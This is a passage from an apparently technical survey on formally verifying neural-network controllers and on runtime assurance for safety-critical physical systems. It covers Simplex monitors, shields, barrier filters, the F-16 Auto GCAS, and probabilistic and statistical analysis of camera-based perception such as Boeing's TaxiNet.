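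Certified training instead uses the verifier's bound as a training target. The bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so the usual training methods can raise it. The software divides the region into boxes, adds a penalty for each box whose lower bound is negative, and splits the boxes where training makes no progress. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one produced by counterexample-guided synthesis.

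Reachable sets can serve the same purpose. Shen and Chou added a penalty for large reachable sets to the training of neural controllers and neural models of motion. The resulting networks had much smaller computed reachable sets and performed only slightly worse on their tasks. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify, but only if the engineer is free to change the network.

Earlier work often used SMT solvers to check the certificate's conditions. One of these, dReal, handles functions such as sine and exponential, up to a numerical tolerance that the user chooses. Li and colleagues argue that such solvers scale poorly mainly because, unlike α,β-CROWN, they cannot make good use of graphics processors. The bounds from α,β-CROWN can also guide training, unlike a solver's yes-or-no answer. Engineers who have written conditions for dReal can run them on α,β-CROWN by changing one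 line of code.

### Treating the network as an uncertainty

Robust control offers a test that doesn't require time steps or dividing the region into boxes. It describes each neuron's activation by a quadratic constraint, as it would a saturating actuator or other troublesome component. If the plant is linear, so is the rest of the loop, because the network's weights only multiply and add. An engineer can then apply an IQC-style test to the whole loop, such as the one He Yin, Peter Seiler and Murat Arcak developed for neural controllers.

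A tanh neuron with input v has an output w that never has the opposite sign and is never larger in size. It therefore satisfies the same constraint as the actuator:

w(v − w) ≥ 0

This constraint is not enough to prove that the loop e′ = 1.2e − tanh(e) is stable, because it allows w = 0, and without any command the error grows by 20 per cent per step. The test should fail, since the loop is unstable for large errors.

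If the engineer considers only errors between −4 and 4, the ratio of tanh(e) to e can be constrained more tightly, to between about 0.25 and 1. The next error is then between 0.2 and 0.95 times the current one, so V = e² falls at every step. This proof covers the same region as the direct check.

The proof doesn't depend on the exact shape of the activation, so it tolerates some uncertainty about the plant. If the command has m times its expected effect, the next error is between 1.2 − m and 1.2 − 0.25m times the current one. The loop remains stable for every m from about 0.81 to 2.19, even if m changes from step to step. The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak extends this to plants with unmodelled dynamics and delays, which engineers describe with further IQCs. A single test then covers both the network's activations and the plant's modelling errors. A reachability tool could also include such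 errors but would have to propagate them through every step.

The cost is conservatism, especially when neurons interact. Take a plant whose next error is e + u, and suppose the network computes

u = −0.5e + tanh(e) − tanh(e)

The last two terms cancel, so the error halves at every step. But if each neuron has only its own constraint, the test has to allow one neuron to output e while the other outputs 0. Under these constraints the next error could be 1.5 times the current one, so the test fails. As in the first example of this section, the description omits a dependence, here the one between the two neurons' outputs.

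A constraint that links the two neurons can restore it. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so for two neurons with inputs v₁ and v₂ and outputs w₁ and w₂,

(w₁ − w₂)( (v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂) ) ≥ 0

Here the inputs are equal, so the left-hand side is −(w₁ − w₂)². This is non-negative only if the outputs are equal too, so the test succeeds. However, a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and adding a constraint for each makes the computation much harder.

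The test also works best for linear plants. An engineer has to treat a nonlinear term, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation, as one more uncertainty. The region the test verifies is an ellipsoid, which may cover only a small part of the states from which the controller works. Li and colleagues say the optimisation methods behind such tests scale poorly.

### Proving the physics separately

For some requirements, an engineer can verify the physics once and then check the network without analysing the motion again. For example, the earlier theorem about the accelerating car covers every controller that obeys the theorem's rule for when to accelerate, including a neural network. A network verifier then only has to show that the network never commands acceleration when the distance is too short, which at 20 m/s meant below 54.35 metres.

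This check involves two inputs and one command. No bounds accumulate from step to step, and the result holds for a trip of any length. However, a safe network can fail the check, because accelerating slightly too early breaks the rule even if the network then brakes harder and never crashes.

The complete argument also depends on two programs of very different reliability. KeYmaera X checks the theorem about the car with a small, well-studied core. The claim about the network comes from a verifier with far more code, which may contain bugs or ignore rounding errors. If an engineer adds that claim to the proof assistant as an assumption and it is false, the final theorem can't be relied on. It would be safer for the verifier to supply its boxes and linear bounds so that the proof assistant can recheck them with exact arithmetic, though this takes longer the more boxes there are.

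### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, the engineer has to change the controller. Blocking the command just before the crash may not help, because the car may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining can prevent the crash but may introduce errors elsewhere.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) developed ReachECO, which repairs learned controllers by changing only selected commands. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. They used a kind of learned controller that becomes a Boolean circuit after training. The verifier can look up this controller's commands instead of bounding a network's output, but it still has to over-approximate the plant's motion.

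The repair proceeds as follows:

1. The software computes reachable sets until some set could become unsafe at the next step.
2. It looks for a different command that keeps this set safe.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for commands that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. A constraint solver chooses one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together, while trying to stay close to the original controller.
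5. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The fourth step is necessary because two repairs may need different commands in the same cell. If the software gets back to the starting states without finding a workable set of commands, it reports "unknown". The controller may still be safe, because the reachable sets are over-approximations.

Kresse and colleagues tested the method on adaptive cruise control, with the distance to the car in front and the relative speed as the two state variables. They repaired five controllers and proved that each will never cause a collision if it starts in any of about 96 per cent of the relevant states in which braking can still prevent a collision. This took 19 seconds on average when the software considered only full braking as a replacement command, and 2 seconds when it was also given in advance the states from which a crash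 is unavoidable.

Retraining controllers of this kind on the failures, with the same advance knowledge, took 25 seconds and changed far more of their behaviour. Retraining ordinary ReLU networks took about half an hour on average, including verification. Part of that difference comes from the type of controller, because a circuit with fixed commands is much easier to verify than a ReLU network. Retraining networks without the advance knowledge never produced a controller that was safe in every simulated run.

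In another test, 1,000 simulated runs of a simple car model showed no unsafe behaviour, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the commands in 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The whole process took 42 seconds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the original problem was a rare fault or a false alarm. If it was a false alarm, the repair only made the controller easier to prove safe, which can still be worthwhile when the change is so small.

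The search becomes slow when the software has to go back many steps. At one setting of the cruise-control problem, repairs took 29 seconds on average when the software learned along the way which states made a crash unavoidable, and 163 seconds when it did not. For larger sets of starting states, some repairs required searching at least 11 steps ahead, which was too many with 11 possible commands.

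### What the verified systems have in common

In nearly all these examples, the engineers know the equations of motion. If they learn the equations from data instead, the proof applies to the learned model. Shen and Chou used learned models to plan how a robot pushes a T-shaped object, including on real hardware, and state that their guarantees apply only to the model. They suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the reachable sets. Such a bound is usually statistical, so it holds with some probability and only under conditions like those in the data.

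Most of the systems also have few state variables, two for the cruise control and four to six for the ARCH problems in the table. The main exception is a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. DiffReach bounded two seconds of its flight in about 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. The bounds were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Over one second, the range for the hand's horizontal position was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled one, and splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced this only to 1.53. The width of the bounds therefore depends on how the variables affect each other as well as on how many there are. In both cases DiffReach bounded the motion only over a short time, which is much less than proving that a controller is safe for all starting states in a large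 region.

Finally, the controllers mostly receive the state directly, as a short list of numbers such as distance and speed. An engineer can include a sensor's error as a disturbance if the error has a known bound. A camera gives the controller an image instead. The function g in the Lyapunov condition would then have to include the image the camera records in each state, and no equation gives that image, as with the camera-based brakes.

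## Runtime monitors and verified backup controllers

It may be impossible to prove that a learned controller working from camera images is safe, but engineers can still limit what it does. Software can check each command before it reaches the plant and switch to a simpler controller if the command would be dangerous. This is called runtime assurance because the checks happen while the system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof then has to cover only the checks and the simpler controller. The proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining.

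### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is called Simplex, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. It has four parts:

- The main controller performs well but has no safety proof. It is often a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple, and an engineer has proved that it keeps the plant safe from a known set of states.
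- The monitor tracks the plant's state and predicts the effect of the main controller's next command.
- The switch sends one of the two controllers' commands to the plant.

The switch has to act early enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe forever. At each step, the software does the following:

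1. The monitor calculates the state that the main controller's command would lead to.
2. If that state is recoverable, the switch passes the command on.
3. If it isn't, the switch sends the backup's command instead. This works because the current state is still recoverable.

By induction, the system never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the main controller does.

The earlier car makes a decision every half second, and its backup is full braking at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop. Holding that speed for half a second covers another 10 metres, so the monitor allows it only when at least 50 metres remain. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 54.35 metres, as before. With 52 metres left, the network may hold the speed, but if the network commands acceleration, the car brakes fully instead.

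A formula for the stopping distance describes the car's recoverable states, but no such formula exists for an aircraft flying over mountains. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. The simulated manoeuvre must be safe and end in a condition that can continue indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle at rest, an aeroplane circling at a safe height and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Simulation avoids having to compute the whole recoverable set in advance, which is difficult, but its predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres. If the plant's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor has to compute a reachable set instead of a single path.

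Simulation also removes the need to prove the backup controller correct. The monitor accepts a command only if the backup controller can supply a complete safe plan for what to do afterwards. Otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 fighters occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

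The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control. Suppose the network in the car keeps commanding acceleration from 52 metres away. The car brakes fully for a second, accelerates for half a second because the next state is recoverable again, and then brakes fully again. This switching back and forth, called chattering, wears out actuators and annoys passengers. A common remedy is to latch the switch, so that the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car having stopped.

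### Shields

If a controller chooses among a few discrete actions, software can work out in advance which are safe in each state. The resulting shield blocks the unsafe actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. An engineer states the requirement in temporal logic, and an algorithm computes the shield from that requirement and a model of the system.

The algorithm resembles the one for "always" in model checking, except that the controller can now choose. It starts with all the states that don't violate the requirement. In each round it keeps only the states with at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the current set:

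W₀ = all states that satisfy the requirement

Wᵢ₊₁ = states in Wᵢ with an action that is certain to lead to Wᵢ

Suppose a vehicle moves towards a wall at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Before each move, the controller chooses "slower", "same" or "faster", which changes the speed by at most one. The first round removes the states in which every action hits the wall: speed 2 with no cells left, and speed 3 with no cells or one cell left. The second round removes speed 3 with two cells left, because even slowing down leads to speed 2 with no cells left. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

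With three cells left at speed 2, the shield blocks "faster" because it would mean reaching the wall at speed 3. It allows "same", which leaves one cell, just enough to stop. With two cells left at speed 2, it allows only "slower".

Some requirements depend on the past, such as a ban on speeding up after a warning until it ends. To enforce this ban, the software adds an automaton that records whether a warning is active, as in LTL model checking. Each added automaton multiplies the number of states, so state explosion affects shields too.

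Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and some errors could wreck a robot. The alternative is to subtract points for dangerous behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues note that the size of this penalty is hard to choose and that a penalty does not guarantee safe behaviour once the robot is in operation. How best to use a shield during training is still an open question.

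### Control barrier function filters

For continuous commands, such as a speed or a braking force, a filter can make the smallest change that keeps the system safe. It uses the barrier condition from the previous section, which limits how fast a safety margin h(x) may shrink. There the condition served to check a controller in advance, whereas a control barrier function filter enforces it while the system is running. If u₀ is the main controller's command and the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter chooses the available command u that

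minimises ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u ) ≥ −αh(x)

The left-hand side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes. The constraint is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem quickly at every step.

Suppose a vehicle must not pass a wall and the controller sets its speed v directly. Let h be the distance left. It shrinks at the rate v, so the inequality becomes

v ≤ αh

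With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may travel at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 metres from the wall. The filter then leaves a command of 2 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 5 m/s to 3 m/s.

The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots anyone can program over the internet, uses filters of this kind to stop the robots from hitting each other. The staff therefore don't have to verify each submitted program before running it.

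Distance alone doesn't work as the margin if the controller sets the acceleration a. The distance still shrinks at the rate v, which no command can change instantly. A car 3 metres from the wall at 5 m/s violates the condition whatever the filter does. The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance, which gives h = d − v²/10 for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The condition then becomes

a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

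At 20 m/s with α = 1, it has these effects:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero, so the filter always has a solution. Finding a margin with this property is the hard part for more complicated plants.

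The filter brakes gradually, whereas Simplex would brake suddenly. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such filters as a fix for chattering, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters and describes Simplex as the better choice for real-time systems with limited computing power.

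### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, where the pilot is the unverified main controller. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

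Auto GCAS works like a Simplex system that simulates its backup manoeuvre to decide when to use it. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

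Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company developed it with the US Air Force and NASA, so the count is partly the maker's own, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

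Before Auto GCAS entered service, the Air Force's research laboratory tested it on 103 flights. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries are a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550. This is far from the standard for commercial aircraft, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But Auto GCAS doesn't need to be that reliable at saving aircraft, because a failed rescue matters only when the pilot is already about to crash, whereas a false alarm could happen on any flight.

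### Safety and interference

Engineers have to measure how much a monitor interferes as well as what it prevents, because a monitor could prevent every crash by keeping every aircraft on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often the monitor intervenes, how much it changes the commands, and how large a set of states it leaves to the main controller.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them unprotected.

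In a 1995 study of when the system should intervene, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many seconds remained before a recovery would have just scraped the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than 1.5 seconds remained, so a system that waits until then doesn't get in the way. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for flying low, which gives them less protection.

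In a filter, the constant α controls part of this trade-off. For the car at 20 m/s, braking starts at 40 + 20/α metres:

| α (per second) | Braking starts at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m |
| 1 | 60 m |
| 4 | 45 m |

A small α gives a smoother ride but makes the car slow down long before it has to. Hobbs and colleagues ran two Simplex monitors and two filters on a simulated vehicle whose controller kept accelerating it towards an obstacle. All four allowed the vehicle a similar range of states, though the filters were slightly more conservative.

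Uncertainty about the plant can reduce performance much more than the choice of method does. If the monitor has to allow for the icy road described earlier, a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 100 metres from the wall instead of 40, even on a dry road, unless the monitor detects that the road is dry.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be good enough, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The extra parts cost money, can themselves fail, and give attackers more to target.

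### When the backup has nowhere to go

A backup controller needs a safe state that the system can reach. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its monitor must ensure that the aeroplane can always reach somewhere to circle.

Two dangers at once can require conflicting manoeuvres, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to enter a no-fly zone. If each danger has its own monitor, engineers can verify the monitors one at a time, but the software needs a rule for which one to act on first. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may break the other limit in the process. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer and costs more to develop.

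The guarantee also depends on the monitor and backup running in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash them, leaving the plant unprotected. Running them on a separate computer prevents a fault in the main controller's operating system from crashing them.

### When the monitor has the wrong information

A correct monitor can cause an accident if its sensors are wrong. If the F-16's navigation system failed, for example, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The software therefore checks that incoming data are plausible and does nothing if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

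Monitors can also catch faults in other components. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with monitors for requirements such as avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But it was doubtful whether the physical robot met some of the requirements that it had seemed to meet in simulation.

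The problem is harder when a neural network supplies the monitor's information. If the network's error has a proven bound, the engineer can add that bound to the required distance, as with any inaccurate distance sensor. Networks that interpret camera images usually have no such bound.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) is a research agenda whose proposals include a runtime layer based on Simplex. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as those that process both language and images. The runtime layer separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. The model can interpret a scene and plan an action, but the action reaches the plant only while the monitor's conditions hold.

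The monitor uses an explicit description of the scene, which lists objects, their positions and the system's uncertainty about them. It doesn't read the model's internal numbers. Formal verification determines which conditions have to hold, and tests help set numerical thresholds, such as the maximum acceptable uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen from tests is not a formal guarantee.

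The response depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a drone uses a foundation model to choose a landing site. If the drone tries to descend too close to a person, a shield can block that one action. If the camera image becomes too unclear to judge the site, the switch can hand control to a verified controller that hovers or abandons the landing. The system can also tighten the limits as uncertainty rises, before any rule is broken.

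This helps when the system detects its own uncertainty. But a model can also leave a pedestrian out of the description without reporting any uncertainty. The monitor would then correctly find that the path in the description is clear, and the drone or car could still hit the pedestrian.

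## Perception, open environments and missing specifications

To detect that a neural network has left a pedestrian out of its description of a scene, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has, and a model of everything a street may contain. Making the verifier faster would not provide either. Even with both, its proof would cover only the network and the surroundings that the engineers had modelled.

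Seshia and colleagues name five challenges for what they call verified AI:

- modelling the environment
- stating formally what the system should do
- modelling a system that learns
- building tools that can handle systems of realistic size
- designing systems that are correct from the start.

Better solvers mainly make it possible to verify larger systems. They help much less with modeling the environment and writing the specification, which people have to do before a solver can start.

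### No formula for a pedestrian

An emergency braking system has to distinguish pedestrians and vehicles from other objects. Proving that it does so requires a formal definition of each kind of road user, and Seshia and colleagues consider writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The camera in their example records colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, so the number of possible images has about 4.3 million digits, and a definition would have to classify every one correctly. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright shape with two legs", for example, would exclude wheelchair users and include statues.

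Machine-learning engineers use labelled examples instead of a specification. The labels give the right answer only for the images in the data set, but a proof needs one for every image the camera might record.

Seshia and colleagues suggest starting from the behaviour of the whole system. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is a statement about positions, which an engineer can formalise. The engineer then works out what the network has to achieve for the car to meet it. For example, the earlier theorem lets a car at 20 m/s accelerate only if it has at least 54.35 metres left. Suppose the true distance is d and the network's estimate d̂ always satisfies

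d̂ ≤ d + 2

The controller can then wait for an estimate of at least 56.35 metres, and the theorem still holds. This requirement does not refer to pedestrians or pixels, and it sets no limit on how much the network can underestimate the distance.

But someone still has to decide which objects count, since a car shouldn't brake hard for a plastic bag. Checking the inequality also requires the true distance for each image, which a simulator or a laser scanner on a test drive can supply. A proof about all images needs a model of which images the camera can record at each distance, so the problem is now a missing model of the environment instead of a missing definition.

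### What a model of the street leaves out

Windows can affect a device driver only through a fixed list of functions, so SLAM's developers could model the driver's environment completely. For a car in traffic, Seshia and colleagues point out, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind the usual proofs about physical systems that fail for autonomous ones:

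- **The state is available as symbols.** A proof about a car approaching a stop sign contains a variable for the sign's position. The real car gets camera images and has to work out the position itself.
- **The designer knows what every agent might do.** The model may be nondeterministic, but it has to be complete. If pedestrians in the model walk at up to 2 m/s, the proof doesn't cover one who runs.
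- **The equations of motion are accurate enough.** If they are wrong, so is any rule about safe actions that engineers derived from them.

Fulton and colleagues tackled the first assumption in an Atari game, Road Runner. Their software compares the screen with stored pictures of the car and the coyote to locate them, and a formal rule then blocks moves that would lead to a collision. The learned controller still receives the whole image, so it can collect bird seed, which the safety model leaves out. Matching stored pictures suits a game that always draws each object the same way, but pedestrians vary much more in appearance. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the matching is reliable.

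Trying to make the model complete by allowing almost anything to happen produces the many false alarms that Seshia and colleagues warned about. They propose instead that software find the weakest assumptions under which the proof works, such as "nobody approaches faster than 3 m/s", and monitor them on the road. By 2020 they had shown this to be feasible only in very simple cases. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

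The system and its surroundings also change. Retraining gives a network new weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Moving a car from Arizona to Norway changes the images its network receives, even though the weights stay the same. Statisticians call this distribution shift, because the new images come from a different probability distribution.

Fulton and colleagues argue that a safety case for self-driving cars based purely on test-drive statistics instead of proofs would need an unrealistic amount of driving, and that even a slight modification should trigger complete recertification. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a fatal Uber crash in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original.

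### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Researchers have tested several remedies on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, a task without pedestrians. Boeing's experimental neural network TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its heading error. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a smaller network that does the same job for a simulated Cessna on a runway. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz of the Reluplex paper.) The aircraft moves at 5 m/s, and its steering angle in degrees is

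φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated distance from the centre line in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 metres off centre and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line.

Their method replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones:

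1. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.
2. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
3. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a network verifier to bound the steering angle in each.
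4. From these bounds and the equations of motion, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from most starting states. The exceptions are mainly states near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

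This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from 200 metres of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also restricted the two extra inputs because extreme values often produced unrealistic images. To check whether the generator was missing real scenes, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce, with a change of one pixel from white to black counting as 1. This measure can detect missing runway markings, but it might miss a small obstacle that changes very few pixels.

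The images were also very small. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 pixels in grey, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128.

Akinwande and colleagues have since improved the generator for their camera-based brakes. The extra inputs of a GAN have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't correspond to a known range of conditions. The new generator's extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. It has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the earlier GAN for colour images. It also reproduces unseen frames better, scoring 0.82 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the GAN.

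With colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the verifier proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all the rest had not yet been analysed. To make this feasible, the study replaced the benchmark's distance-estimating network with a simpler one. In about ten GPU hours, the verifier could prove 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with the original. However, the replacement misjudged the distance by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the original, so an engineer who chose it because it was easier to verify would have to accept more than twice the average error.

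### Replacing perception with error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed Boeing's full-size TaxiNet without modelling the camera or the network's weights. They measured how often the network makes each kind of mistake and gave these rates to a probabilistic model checker.

Probabilistic model checking works on a Markov chain, a transition system in which each step has a probability. Instead of asking whether the system can reach a bad state, the engineer asks how likely it is to do so. Let P(s, s′) be the probability of stepping from s to s′, and let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. In bad states pₖ is always 1. In all other states,

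p₀(s) = 0

pₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) pₖ(s′), summed over all next states s′

Like the algorithm for "eventually", this one works backwards, here from the bad states, but it averages over the successors instead of checking whether they are all in a set. If the designer doesn't know the probabilities of some choices, such as what a pedestrian will do, the checker can assume the worst choice at each step.

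To get the probabilities for TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted its outputs into a few categories. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network reports "left" in 2,139 of 7,035 cases, so the model assigns this mistake a probability of 30.4 per cent. A similar table covers the aircraft's position, which has five categories from far left to far right. The model represents the aircraft and its controller as a simple transition system in which each decision is to go straight, turn left or turn right.

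The published model is small enough to work through by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The most likely way to leave the taxiway in three moves is this:

1. The controller turns right, usually because the network has reported a heading to the left. The probability is 26.6 per cent.
2. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. The controller goes straight instead of turning back, with a probability of 19.9 per cent.
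3. The aircraft is now far to the right. The controller goes straight again, with a probability of 17.2 per cent.

Multiplying these gives 0.91 per cent. The corresponding route on the left has a probability below 0.01 per cent, because the network recognises a heading to the left much more reliably. The model is too crude for 0.91 per cent to be a good estimate for a real aircraft, but Boeing can tell from the difference between the two sides where more training data would help. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may cause this difference.

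They also tested a runtime check that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. About 82 per cent of images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. In the model, the chance of that happening is about one in 30 million. Using the error rates for images that pass, the same three-move calculation gives about 0.4 per cent.

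This last figure depends on the ten images failing independently, but dirt on the lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too. Likewise, if one patch of glare can cause all three mistakes that take the aircraft off the taxiway, the true probability may be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Akinwande and colleagues also let the conditions change at every step, but their proof covers every possible sequence of conditions. It therefore still holds if the light stays the same, whereas a calculation that multiplies probabilities may not.

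The error rates are also only estimates. The network never reported "right" for a heading to the left in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this mistake a probability of zero, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to compute confidence intervals, but it could not handle more than 4 steps within two hours. The ordinary calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

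Finally, the method assumes that the test images are representative and that the distribution of images never changes. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both gives an error rate of 27 per cent, and so a 2.1 per cent chance of three mistakes in a row if the errors are independent. But the light doesn't change at random from one image to the next. The chance is 9.8 per cent on a dark trip and below 0.1 per cent on a bright one, so the average over equal numbers of each is 4.9 per cent.

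Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition and connect them. For a bright stretch followed by a dark one, the total probability of failure from each starting state is

b₁ + A₁b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ list, for each starting state, the probabilities of failing during the bright and dark stretches, and A₁ gives the probabilities of surviving the bright stretch and ending in each state. The paper also derives bounds that hold for any order of conditions, so an engineer doesn't have to predict when the light will change. An expert still has to name the conditions and collect images for each, and the result doesn't cover conditions left off the list, such as fog if nobody included it.

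### Statistical bounds on perception error

Robust control and runtime monitors need a limit on the sensor's error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that supplies one for any network, however large. The engineer runs the network on n calibration images with known distances, sorts the errors by size, and takes the one in position

(n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

as the bound. The error on a new image then exceeds this bound with a probability of at most δ. With 999 images and δ = 1 per cent, the bound is the 990th smallest error. If that is 1.8 metres, the controller can subtract 1.8 metres from every estimate.

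The method doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution, but it requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the combined images is equally likely. Calibration in summer therefore gives no guarantee for winter. Even on the same road, changing the controller can violate the condition, because the car then reaches different positions and records different images.

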